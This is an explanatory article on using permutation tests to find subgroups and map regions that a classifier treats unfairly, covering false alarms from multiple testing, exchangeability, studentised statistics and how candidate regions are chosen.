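# Permutation tests for finding the subgroups and regions a classifier treats unfairly

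## What the audit tests and why searching many groups gives false alarms

A fairness audit compares how an automated decision system treats one group of people with how it treats everyone else. If an auditor checks many groups, some will look badly treated purely by chance. A permutation test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the decisions among the people at random and measures how large the gaps between groups become when group membership cannot have affected the decisions.

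The law increasingly requires such audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit in the past year. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including some credit-scoring systems, to check for possible biases. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that such rules require an audit but give little guidance on how to judge its evidence.

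### Three rates and the gap between groups

A binary classifier sorts each case into one of two classes. Many classifiers compute a score first, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will repay, and assign the positive class when the score passes a threshold. In lending, the positive class is approval. Three rates describe how a classifier treats a group:

- The positive rate is the share of the group that the classifier puts in the positive class.
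- The true positive rate is that share among the members who really belong there, which in lending means the people who would repay.
- The false positive rate is that share among the members who do not belong there, the people who would default.

In one district, 60 of 100 loan applicants would repay and 40 would not. A classifier that approves 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 has a true positive rate of 0.75, a false positive rate of 0.25 and a positive rate of 0.55. In a second district, only 40 of 100 applicants would repay. With the same true and false positive rates, the classifier approves 30 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60, so its positive rate is 0.45, ten percentage points lower than in the first district.

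Which rate should be equal is a question about fairness that no statistical test can settle. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard names: statistical parity means equal positive rates, equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, and equal odds means that both true and false positive rates are equal. Measuring the positive rate requires only the classifier's decisions. The other two rates also require each person's true outcome, which is often expensive to collect, and nobody ever observes whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

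Whichever rate the auditor picks, the difference between a group's rate and the rate for everyone else is a disparity statistic. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lending model that approves 40% of one group and 60% of everyone else, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The usual definition of fairness puts a ceiling on such gaps. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write it as

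$$|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } G,$$

where $m(G)$ is the classifier's performance on group $G$, $m(\cdot)$ its performance on the whole data set, and $\epsilon$ some small tolerance. (The comparison here is with everybody, the group included, which shrinks the gap a little. A group that makes up a fifth of the data and trails the rest by 20 points trails the overall rate by 16.) The trouble with a fixed $\epsilon$ is that it ignores how many people stand behind $m(G)$. In a group with one member, accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the gap is large almost whatever the classifier does.

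### Testing one group

Even a fair system will show some gaps by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large those gaps tend to be. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "no unfairness". The p-value is the probability of getting a disparity statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most a level $\alpha$ fixed in advance, commonly 0.05.

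Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error. Calling the auditor's false positive a "false alarm" avoids confusion with the classifier's false positives. The opposite mistake is missing unfairness that exists, and a test's power is the probability that it detects unfairness of a given size when it is there. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the classifier is fair, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that it is fair. A large p-value does not show that the classifier is fair either, because a test with little power also returns large p-values for unfair classifiers.

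A small example shows where a p-value comes from. Twenty people apply for loans, four from each of five districts. The classifier approves ten of them but rejects all four applicants from District A. The positive rate is 0 in District A and 10/16, or 0.625, elsewhere.

Suppose the auditor had chosen District A in advance, perhaps because of an earlier complaint. The null hypothesis is that the district plays no part, so the ten approvals could equally well have gone to any ten of the 20 applicants. (Statisticians call this property, that every shuffled data set is as likely as the real one, exchangeability.) There are $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways to hand ten approvals to 20 people. If District A gets none, all ten go to the other 16 applicants, which can happen in $\binom{16}{10} = 8{,}008$ ways. The same counting covers every other outcome for the district:

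| Approvals in District A | Arrangements | Share of all arrangements | Positive rate elsewhere minus rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,008 | 0.043 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 45,760 | 0.248 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 77,220 | 0.418 | 0 |
| 3 | 45,760 | 0.248 | −0.313 |
| 4 | 8,008 | 0.043 | −0.625 |

This is the null distribution of the gap, the values it takes when the null hypothesis is true. No arrangement treats District A worse than the observed one, so the p-value is 8,008/184,756, or 0.043, just under the conventional 0.05. If the auditor would also have objected to a classifier that favoured District A, the bottom row must be counted too, and the p-value would be 0.087.

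That is a complete permutation test. It relies only on counting, so it needs no bell curve or minimum group size. With thousands of applicants, no computer can list every arrangement, so the auditor draws a large random sample of shuffles. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, set out the procedure for two groups: compute the statistic on the real data, recompute it on each shuffle, and reject at level $\alpha$ if the real value exceeds the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the shuffled values. If the two groups' data come from the same distribution, the test gives a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$.

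### Testing many groups

The p-value of 0.043 is correct only if the auditor picked District A before seeing the decisions. If the auditor instead looked at all five districts and chose A because its four refusals stood out, the p-value must measure how often chance leaves at least one of the five without a single approval. A shuffle that left District B with no approvals would have led the auditor to make the same complaint about B, so that shuffle has to count too, which raises the p-value. To account for this, the auditor can repeat the whole search on every shuffle.

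The general problem is easiest to see with independent tests. If an auditor runs $m$ of them at level $\alpha$ and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of no false alarm at all is $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. For independent tests of a perfectly fair classifier at the 5% level, it is 0.40 for ten tests, 0.64 for 20 and 0.994 for 100. An auditor who runs 100 such tests and reports every significant result is therefore almost certain to report unfairness that doesn't exist.

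The expected number of false alarms is $m\alpha$, which is five for 100 tests at $\alpha = 0.05$. Neill and Moore (2005), in *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection*, use this calculation to argue against testing every location on a map separately, because the auditor either gets many false alarms or sets $\alpha$ so low that the test loses most of its power.

In fairness audits, $m$ quickly becomes large. Himmelreich and colleagues combine three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities to get 2,592 groups, so about 130 false alarms are expected at the 5% level. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, also allow a subgroup to include several values of an attribute, such as two age bands out of five. Four attributes with five values each then give about a million subgroups and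 about 50,000 expected false alarms. Zhang and Neill therefore call it trivial to find *some* subgroup where predictions and outcomes disagree. An audit needs to test whether the disagreement is larger than an unbiased classifier would show after the same search.

Real candidate subgroups are not independent, because they overlap, as women and Black women do. Even the five separate districts share the same ten approvals, so more approvals in one leave fewer for the others. The formula above is therefore only a guide to the family-wise error rate in a real audit, but the expected number of false alarms is still $m\alpha$ however the tests depend on one another.

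Some auditors can accept a few false findings if most of what they report is real. For them, the relevant measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Suppose a classifier treats 50 of 1,000 candidate subgroups unfairly, and the test has 80% power at the 5% level. The auditor can expect to find 40 of the 50, along with 47.5 false alarms from the other 950. More than half of the reported subgroups would then be ones the classifier treats fairly, even though each result was significant at the 5% level.

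False alarms also tend to look the worst, because small groups have the most extreme rates. Sacharidis and colleagues examined 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America from 2021, of which the bank had granted 62%. One cell of their map, in Iowa, held five applications, all refused. With a refusal rate of 0.38, five applications would all be refused by chance with probability $0.38^5$, about 0.008, so a map with a thousand cells of that size would have around eight such cells by chance. A cell in northern California with almost 8,000 applications and an approval rate of 84% is far stronger evidence that outcomes vary by place, even though its rate is much less extreme.

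Places picked for their extreme numbers may not stay extreme, as happened with breast cancer deaths in two US counties. In 1993 Congress ordered an investigation of breast cancer on Long Island, and added Schoharie in upstate New York and Tolland in Connecticut because they had the highest death rates in 1983–87 among northeastern counties with at least 30 cases. In *Breast Cancer Clusters in the Northeast United States*, Kulldorff, Feuer and colleagues (1997) looked at the next five years, when Schoharie had 19.8% fewer deaths than expected and Tolland 16.3% fewer. The same rule applied to those years would have picked Essex in New York and Hancock in Maine, which had 27.3% and 26.3% more deaths than expected. Neither excess was significant once the analysis allowed for the search over many places.

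Kulldorff and colleagues call this preselection bias, meaning that the same cases are used both to suggest the hypothesis and to test it. Long Island's death rate was only 12.7% above that of the rest of the Northeast, but the excess remained significant after allowing for the search (p = 0.0001) because it was based on 2,935 deaths, compared with 51 in Essex. The result for Hancock does not rule out a real excess there. With 53 expected deaths, the excess would have had to reach 76% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

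### "Is it unfair?" and "where?"

Sacharidis and colleagues separate two questions that an audit has to answer: whether the algorithm is fair, and if not, where it is unfair. The null hypothesis for the first question is that none of the candidate subgroups is treated differently. A single p-value is enough to reject it, but rejection establishes only that at least one subgroup is treated differently, not which one. The subgroup with the largest statistic is the obvious choice, but its close neighbours and the groups that overlap it often score nearly as high.

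The breast cancer study found very strong evidence for at least one cluster but could not fix its boundary precisely. The best-fitting area ran from New York City to Philadelphia and scored 35.7 on the study's scale, while a smaller area covering Philadelphia and part of New Jersey scored 34.4. A handful of deaths in different places could have changed the boundary, and some counties inside it had rates well below the regional average. Kulldorff and colleagues therefore report only the "approximate location" of a cluster. An auditor who names a particular district as the victim of unfair lending likewise needs more evidence than one who claims only that lending is unfair somewhere.

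### Where the method comes from

The practice of searching everywhere and then correcting for the search developed in the study of disease clusters. Its best-known form is the spatial scan statistic, which Martin Kulldorff published in 1997 and the program SaTScan implements. In 2016 Zhang and Neill applied the idea to classifiers. They scanned combinations of attributes instead of areas on a map, and simulated outcomes from the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of shuffling. In 2023 Sacharidis and colleagues went back to scanning areas on a map, with location as the protected attribute. Lettich and colleagues have since extended the search from where a person lives to the combinations of places they regularly visit.

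## Deciding which hypothesis to test and what to shuffle

The p-value of 0.043 for District A came from shuffling approvals among all 20 applicants, so it was evidence against the claim that the district played no part in who was approved. An auditor who shuffles something else tests a different claim. If the claim being tested is stricter than the auditor's fairness standard, a classifier that meets the standard can still fail the test.

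### Exchangeability

Every permutation test relies on exchangeability, which Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, call the "randomization hypothesis". Let $X$ be the data and $G$ a set of ways to rearrange them, such as all the ways to reassign applicants to districts. The condition is that, if the null hypothesis is true,

$$gX \overset{d}{=} X \quad \text{for every } g \in G,$$

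meaning that the rearranged data have the same probability distribution as the original data.

The protection against false alarms follows from this condition alone. Suppose the auditor draws $B$ random shuffles and computes the disparity statistic on each. With the real value, that makes $B+1$ numbers, and under the null hypothesis the real one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The chance that it lands in the top 5% is at most 5%, whatever the statistic and however few people the data contain. Writing $T_{obs}$ for the real value and $T_b$ for the value on shuffle $b$, the p-value is

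$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 20 of 999 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. The 1 added to both counts includes the real data as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever the real gap was larger than the gap in every shuffle.

Lettich and colleagues use this rule. DiCiccio and colleagues' algorithm box instead counts the shuffles with a *smaller* statistic than the real data and never divides by the number of shuffles, so in the example it would return 979 instead of 0.021. This is clearly a slip, because their text elsewhere describes the p-value correctly, but anyone who writes code from the box would need to correct that line.

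Randomization can guarantee exchangeability in an experiment, but not in an audit. Ritzwoller and colleagues start from Ronald Fisher's 1935 experiment with a colleague who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four each way, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a guesser gets them all right with probability 1/70. Exchangeability holds here because Fisher shuffled the cups. An auditor cannot assign people to races or districts at random, so in an audit exchangeability is an assumption about what a fair classifier's results would look like. That assumption can fail for reasons other than unfairness, for example when neighbours have similar outcomes because they share a labour market. For this reason, Jafta and colleagues reject null hypotheses based on shuffling for some maps.

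When the auditor knows about such structure, the shuffle can preserve it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses matched sets in which variants of one profile carry different group labels. It permutes the labels only within each set, because shuffling across sets would destroy the dependence between variants. This shuffle cannot test one of the benchmark's statistics, which depends only on the highest and lowest values in each set. Reordering a set changes neither value, so every shuffle returns the observed statistic and the p-value is always 1. The benchmark's software blocks that combination.

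### Strong and weak null hypotheses

DiCiccio and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "no difference" between groups $A$ and $B$. The strong (or sharp) null hypothesis is that the groups have identical distributions, $P_A = P_B$. The weak null hypothesis is that they agree on one chosen metric, $\theta(P_A) = \theta(P_B)$, though they may otherwise differ.

Auditors usually care about the weak null. The two lending districts described earlier had equal true and false positive rates, so the classifier satisfies equal odds. The strong null is still false, because 60% of applicants would repay in one district and only 40% in the other. A test whose guarantees hold only under the strong null therefore has no guarantees for these districts.

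The two hypotheses are equivalent when the auditor looks only at yes/no decisions and compares positive rates, because the positive rate determines the whole distribution. That is why the District A example needed no extra care. With true positive rates, average errors or the AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one), equal values do not imply identical distributions. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) warns that permutation tests of such parameters are not valid in general, even with unlimited data, and that practitioners often misunderstand this.

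### Why an ordinary shuffle can reject too often

The problem is easiest to see with a difference of means. Suppose the auditor compares a model's average error in group $A$, with $n_A$ people and variance $\sigma_A^2$, and in group $B$, with $n_B$ people and variance $\sigma_B^2$. The true averages are equal, so the weak null holds. The observed gap between the two sample means varies by chance, with variance

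$$V_{true} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}.$$

Shuffling pours everyone into one pool and deals out two new groups, so both new groups have the pool's variance,

$$\sigma_{pool}^2 = \frac{n_A\sigma_A^2 + n_B\sigma_B^2}{n_A + n_B}.$$

In large samples, the gap between the shuffled groups therefore has variance

$$V_{shuffle} = \sigma_{pool}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}.$$

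The group sizes are swapped between the two variances, so the variances agree only if the groups are equally large or equally variable. Chung and Romano (2013) give this condition for comparing means in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*.

Let $A$ be a minority of 100 people whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, and $B$ a majority of 900 with a standard deviation of 1. The observed gap between their mean errors has a standard deviation of 0.30, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.14. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the gap exceeds about 0.28 in either direction, and chance alone produces a gap that large 36% of the time. If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that the minority's errors are less variable, the test gives a false alarm only about three times in 100,000, but it will also miss many real gaps. Collecting ten times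 as much data in both groups changes neither false alarm rate, because the ratio between the variances of the observed and shuffled gaps stays the same.

This problem especially affects fairness audits, which routinely compare small groups with large ones. Chung and Romano also point out that if a test rejects far too often when the means are equal, it will reject far too often when they differ slightly, and some of those rejections will point in the wrong direction. The auditor would then conclude that the better-treated group is the one being treated worse. The problem is more severe for medians, where even equal group sizes do not help.

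### Studentising the statistic

The repair is to divide the gap by an estimate of its own standard deviation:

$$S = \frac{\bar{X}_A - \bar{X}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}},$$

where $\bar{X}_A$ and $\bar{X}_B$ are the sample means and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the sample variances. The auditor recomputes the denominator on every shuffle. In the example it comes to about 0.30 on the real data and about 0.14 on the shuffled data, so $S$ has a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. In large samples both distributions approach the standard normal curve, and the shuffles again show how large a value chance would produce. (Dividing every gap by the same fixed number would achieve nothing, because the ranks would not change.)

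Chung and Romano prove that studentising works for a wide class of metrics, building on Neuhaus's 1993 result for censored data. The studentised test is still exact under the strong null, because a permutation test is then exact for any statistic. DiCiccio and colleagues add that studentising limits the chance of rejecting in the wrong direction to $\alpha/2$.

The guarantee under the weak null is only approximate and needs reasonably large groups. If a group has five creditworthy applicants and the classifier approves all five, the estimated variance of its true positive rate is zero, which is implausible. Searching many subgroups adds another difficulty. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) notes that studentising alone does not stop the distribution of a maximum statistic from depending on the unknown distribution of the data. The largest of many statistics depends on how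 much each one varies and how they vary together, and a shuffle can alter both. *Prepivoted permutation tests* adds a bootstrap step to handle the maximum of several studentised gaps. An auditor who searches hundreds of subgroups should still studentise, but studentising alone does not give the same guarantee as it does for one pair of groups.

Studentising is sometimes unnecessary. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026) shows that, in experiments with paired participants, its ordinary test has the correct level under the weak null, partly because the unpaired participants split into two groups of equal size. But without studentising, equal group sizes don't guarantee the correct level in an audit of error rates.

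### How much difference it makes

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people. Each person had an 80% chance of belonging to the positive class in group $A$ and a 20% chance in group $B$. The classifier was right 90% of the time for both classes in both groups, so its false negative rate (the share of positive cases it misses) was 10% in each group. The classifier was fair by that metric, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the hypothesis of equal false negative rates in 5% of the 10,000 simulated data sets.

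| Method | Rejection rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Permutation test, unstudentised | 0.1216 |
| Permutation test, studentised | 0.0486 |
| Basic bootstrap, unstudentised | 0.1078 |

The bootstrap resamples people with replacement inside each group and uses the spread of the resampled gaps.

The unstudentised test fails even though the groups are the same size, because only positive cases enter a false negative rate. On average there are 160 of them in $A$ and 40 in $B$, while a shuffle deals about 100 to each group. The variance of the gap is

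$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{160} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{40} = 0.0028$$

in reality and

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100} = 0.0018$$

in the shuffles. The real standard deviation is 1.25 times the shuffled one, which implies a rejection rate of about 12%, almost exactly what the simulation found. So the number to check is how many people stand in each rate's denominator.

DiCiccio and colleagues also criticised *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), a tool that searches for subgroups in which a program's outputs are associated with a protected attribute such as race or age. FairTest checks whether a model's errors fall unevenly by measuring the Pearson correlation between the attribute and the error. For small samples, it gets the p-value from an unstudentised permutation test. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 people, each with an attribute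 $x$ between 0 and 1 and an error equal to random noise divided by $x^2$. The errors are uncorrelated with $x$ but far more spread out when $x$ is small. At the 5% level, FairTest's method found a correlation in 75.08% of data sets, compared with 4.28% for the studentised version.

The 75% comes from a stress test and does not show how often FairTest goes wrong in practice. Errors at $x = 0.01$ are 10,000 times as spread out as at $x = 1$, which few real models would match. The simulated samples were also larger than those the method was meant for, since Tramèr and colleagues describe using permutation tests in subgroups of up to about 1,000 people and faster approximations in larger ones. The criticism of the logic still stands, because they write that they aim only to find correlation, not to verify independence. Their null is therefore a weak null, and shuffling an unstudentised correlation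 does not test it properly.

A second simulation suggests that FairTest's test cannot be relied on to detect every kind of dependence. The attribute now started at 1, and the spread of the errors again depended on it. FairTest's method rejected in 0.99% of data sets, less often than if it had rejected at random 5% of the time. The studentised test rejected in 5.01%, so it had no real power either. Correlation is the wrong statistic for detecting unequal spread, however the data are shuffled.

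DiCiccio and colleagues compared men and women in two standard real-world data sets, one on reoffending and one on income. They varied the sample size from about 950 to 4,500 people and found that the test could detect smaller gaps in true and false positive rates in larger samples. Their rule of thumb is that a gap becomes significant at about twice its standard deviation. For two groups with true positive rates near 0.9, a gap of five percentage points meets that threshold when each group has 288 positive cases. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. If only 20% of a group are positive cases, the group must have 1,440 people to include 288 of them. With enough data even a trivial gap becomes significant, so the auditor must still judge whether it is large enough to matter.

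### Five ways to generate fair data

Studentising corrects the statistic. The auditor can also change how the comparison data are made, and published audits do this in several ways.

| What the auditor does | Null hypothesis this implies | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles predictions over everyone | Predictions have the same distribution in every group, whatever the true outcomes | Permutation test |
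| Shuffles predictions within each true-outcome class | Among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group | Permutation test |
| Permutes the protected label, keeping each person's prediction and outcome together | The label carries no information about predictions and outcomes jointly | Permutation test |
| Redraws each person's result at the overall rate | Everyone has the same probability of a positive result, independently of everyone else | Parametric simulation |
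| Redraws each person's true outcome from the classifier's predicted probability | The predicted probabilities are correct for everyone | Parametric simulation |

Lettich and colleagues shuffle predictions over everyone. This suits an audit of positive rates but not one of true positive rates, because it also breaks the link between predictions and outcomes. In the two lending districts, the classifier approves half of all applicants and 75% of the creditworthy ones. After such a shuffle, it would approve only about half of the creditworthy ones. The shuffled data would then describe a classifier whose predictions are unrelated to creditworthiness, rather than a fair version of the audited one.

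Shuffling within outcome classes avoids this. The auditor shuffles approvals among the people who would repay, and separately among those who would default, so each district keeps its own mix of the two. DiCiccio and colleagues state the condition as equal distributions of features within each class. For a yes/no decision, equal true and false positive rates are enough, for the same reason that equal positive rates were enough before. In the false-negative-rate simulation, this shuffle would have kept the actual numbers of positive cases in $A$ and $B$ and given a valid test without studentising. For scores, the classes can still differ in spread, so the auditor should studentise as well.

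The same method works for other variables the auditor wants to hold fixed. Tramèr and colleagues reanalysed graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In their test sample, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. When they compared applicants only within departments, they found no significant difference overall (p = 0.80), and the one department with a significant gap favoured women. Shuffling gender within departments tests whether men and women who apply to the same department are admitted at different rates, while shuffling it across the whole university tests for a difference in admission rates from any source. Whether applicants' choice of department excuses the gap is a policy question.

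Permuting the protected label keeps each person's prediction and outcome together, but it tests the strong null that the pair has the same distribution in every group. The test can therefore reject because the groups differ in how many people would repay, which is why this shuffle failed in the false-negative-rate simulation. It fits better when the auditor wants to compare whole distributions, because the strong null is then the intended hypothesis. For example, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) holds each person's error fixed, reassigns the group labels and measures the distance between the groups' entire error curves.

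The two parametric simulations draw new results instead of rearranging the observed ones. Sacharidis and colleagues keep everyone's location fixed and draw each result at random, using the observed overall positive rate as the probability of a positive. The total number of positives therefore varies between simulated data sets, whereas a shuffle keeps it fixed. This difference hardly matters in a large audit but can matter in a small one. For the 20 loan applicants, redrawing each decision with probability 0.5 produces a gap as bad as District A's with probability 0.015, compared with 0.043 under shuffling. Many redrawn data sets with no approvals in District A also have fewer than ten approvals elsewhere, so the gap is smaller. The shuffle is the safer choice because its guarantee does not depend on estimating the overall rate well. To audit true positive rates, Sacharidis and colleagues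 first discard everyone outside the positive class, which avoids the problem of different outcome mixes. They did this with 61,266 serious crimes in Los Angeles, of which their classifier had recognised 58%.

Zhang and Neill instead simulate outcomes from the classifier's own probabilities, so their null hypothesis is that the classifier is well calibrated, not that it treats groups equally. A classifier that approves one group half as often as another passes if its predicted risks are right. This helps explain two apparently conflicting findings about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, while Zhang and Neill found no significant bias along racial lines. Both can be right, because ProPublica compared error rates and Zhang and Neill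 compared predicted with observed risk.

### What recent toolkits do

The studentised test is now available in *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025). It implements the method of DiCiccio and colleagues, then applies a Holm–Bonferroni correction for the number of subgroups. It uses a formula for the variance where one exists and otherwise runs a bootstrap on every shuffle, which is slow. DiCiccio and colleagues' own implementation is faster because it bootstraps only the real data and divides the shuffled gaps by their own standard deviation. With 1,000 shuffles and 1,000 bootstrap samples, this reduces the work from about a million evaluations to about 2,000.

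When testing women under 25, for example, the meval toolbox compares them with people who are neither female nor under 25, leaving out young men and older women. A significant result therefore doesn't show how young women fare relative to everyone else. Results can also depend on the metric. In a meval case study of a model that reads chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant gap between racial groups in specificity, the share of negative cases classified correctly, but not in AUC. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, though a single threshold produced different error rates.

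*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) permutes labels to test groups defined by race and gender together. Its toolkit reports "u-values", which run in the opposite direction to p-values, so a u-value near zero means that the disparity is consistent with chance. Readers used to p-values could easily mistake it for strong evidence of unfairness.

Souligne and Subbian tried the toolkit on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months. The true positive rate was 0.78 for white women and 0.45 for white men, a gap of 0.33, yet after 200 permutations the u-values were close to zero. They conclude that they cannot firmly attribute the disparities to group membership. They also warn that u-values tend towards zero whenever group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, regardless of how the model behaves.

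The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. The test data included 238 white women and 247 white men. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the full cohort, each rate is based on about 45 patients, and an ordinary two-group comparison of the observed gap of 0.33 gives a p-value of about 0.001. Multiplying by six, for the six possible pairs of four groups, still leaves it below 0.01, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. More likely, the u-values describe a different quantity, since the toolkit calculates them from error rates that it estimates with a model of the outcome, conditional on the patients' other characteristics. An auditor who wants to test whether the observed gap could be due to chance should shuffle the predictions among the patients who had surgery and recompute that gap.

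## Choosing the candidate regions and the score that compares them

The five districts in the loan example had predefined boundaries. Most maps don't, because land can be divided in endlessly many ways. The auditor must choose which areas to compare with the rest of the map and how to score each comparison, and a poor choice of either can hide a real gap.

### From a map to a list of regions

The simplest way to choose candidate regions is to divide the map into a grid and treat each cell as a region. Sacharidis and colleagues used a grid of 100 by 50 cells for US mortgage applications and one of 20 by 20 cells for crimes in Los Angeles. The auditor compares the people inside each cell with everyone outside it. But an unfairly treated area may be much larger or smaller than a cell, or may lie across the corner where four cells meet.

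Candidates of several sizes help with the first difficulty. In a second analysis of the mortgage data, Sacharidis and colleagues picked 100 centres among the applicants' locations using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into compact clusters. They drew 20 squares around each centre, with sides from 0.1 to 2 degrees (roughly 10 to 200 kilometres), which gave 2,000 overlapping candidates.

Lettich and colleagues also shift the grid boundaries. They covered a test area in Atlanta, less than five kilometres across, with 40 grids. They used eight cell sizes, from 50 metres (about a city block) to 1,000 metres, and five versions of each grid, each shifted right and up by another fifth of a cell. Because the grids shift in both directions at once, they still miss some alignments. For example, if a cell-sized square lines up with the first grid horizontally but sits half a cell too high, no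 cell of that size in the five grids covers more than 56% of it. Shifting the grid separately in each direction would take 25 versions per cell size and raise that figure to 90%.

Their candidates can also be combinations of cells, since they audit the places people regularly visit. For each person, they keep the cells where that person stopped on the most days, up to eight, and they test every combination found in at least one person's list. Someone with eight cells belongs to 255 combinations.

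An auditor could instead try every possible circle or rectangle. The task is finite because two circles that contain the same people get the same score. Namjoo, McClelland and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Region-Aggregated Spatial Scan Statistics*, give upper limits of $n^3$ distinct circles and $n^4$ distinct rectangles for $n$ locations. The mortgage data have 50,647 locations, so the limit for circles is about 130 trillion. The program FlexScan searches connected sets of up to 15 areas instead of fixed shapes. Namjoo and colleagues warn that this is slow and can overfit, which here means picking an oddly shaped region that happens to fit the noise.

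Most searches also limit the size of a region, commonly to half the population, because a finding about a region with 90% of the people is easier to understand as a finding about the other 10%. Lettich and colleagues used the same guideline to set their coarsest grid, and they suggest matching the finest grid to the smallest locally meaningful area. *Geovisual analytics to enhance spatial scan statistic interpretation* compares eight searches for clusters of cervical cancer deaths in the US, with limits from 4% to 50%, and shows that the reported clusters change in place and size with the limit.

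Many data sets don't give exact addresses. The mortgage records give only each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area, so Sacharidis and colleagues placed every applicant at the tract's centre. A square therefore includes all of a tract's applicants if it covers the centre and none if it doesn't. Namjoo and colleagues recommend replacing each centre with 20 to 50 random points inside the tract and dividing the tract's counts equally among them. In their simulations, this recovered artificial clusters more accurately than using centres did. Part of the improvement may come from the simulation design. They drew a separate random outcome for every point, so a tract with 50 points supplied 50 observations, while a tract represented by its centre supplied one. An auditor who uses this method should first shuffle whole decisions among applicants, then divide each tract's totals among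 its points.

### How boundaries can create or hide a gap

Slides by Sacharidis and colleagues include a map of 16 people with two outcomes, eight of each. If one outcome is refusal (R) and the other approval (A), the map looks like this:

| | Far west | Mid-west | Mid-east | Far east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | R | R | A | A |
| Row 2 | R | A | R | A |
| Row 3 | R | R | A | A |
| Row 4 | R | R | A | A |

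A line down the middle reveals a large gap, with seven of eight people refused in the west and one of eight in the east. The gap disappears if the auditor compares the four rows instead, because half the people in each row are refused. Someone who wanted to hide the disparity could choose the rows, much as politicians gerrymander by drawing electoral boundaries to get the result they want.

It can also happen by accident. Statistical results depend on the size and boundaries of the areas used, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, date its discovery to 1934 and its name to 1979. They distinguish a scale effect, where changing the size of the areas changes the result, from a zonal effect, where redrawing the boundaries does. For example, a system may look fair across census tracts but unfair across zip codes. They advise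 researchers to repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of boundaries and report how the results vary.

Boundaries can also create a false gap. Cutting the 16-person map into single-person cells would make even a fair lender look extreme in every cell.

If an auditor publishes a single grid, a developer could also tune a model to pass on that grid. *B-Fair* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could steer a model towards very different fairness results under different divisions of space without losing accuracy. Using grids of many sizes and alignments makes such tuning harder.

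### Fixing the list before seeing the outcomes

The auditor must settle the list of candidate regions before looking at who was approved. Suppose an auditor looks at the 16-person map first and draws a winding boundary around exactly the eight people who were refused. The approval rate is 0% inside and 100% outside. There are 12,870 ways to assign eight refusals among 16 people, and only one puts all eight inside this boundary, so a permutation test of that one region gives a p-value of 1/12,870, or about 0.00008. But the auditor could draw such a boundary on any map with eight refusals, even if coin tosses had decided who was refused.

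This is the same preselection bias as in the breast cancer counties, because the auditor fitted the boundary to the real outcomes and then kept it fixed while shuffling. The auditor can avoid it by building the candidates from information that the shuffle leaves unchanged. Sacharidis and colleagues chose their centres from locations only, and Lettich and colleagues built their combinations from movements only. A rule that uses the outcomes is still valid if the auditor reruns the whole rule on every shuffle.

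The same discipline applies to the size limit and to the area chosen for comparison. Abdurrob and Kulldorff (2016), in *SaTScan Tutorial #3*, searched for unusual rates of breast cancer in New York State. An area around Binghamton had a low rate, but not significantly low compared with the whole state (p = 0.188). When they removed New York City and its surroundings from the data, almost exactly the same area had a p-value of 0.0000048. Upstate New York has a slightly higher rate than the city, so Binghamton's rate looked lower when compared with upstate alone. Either comparison could be reasonable, but an auditor who tries both and reports the smaller p-value has searched more widely than that p-value accounts for.

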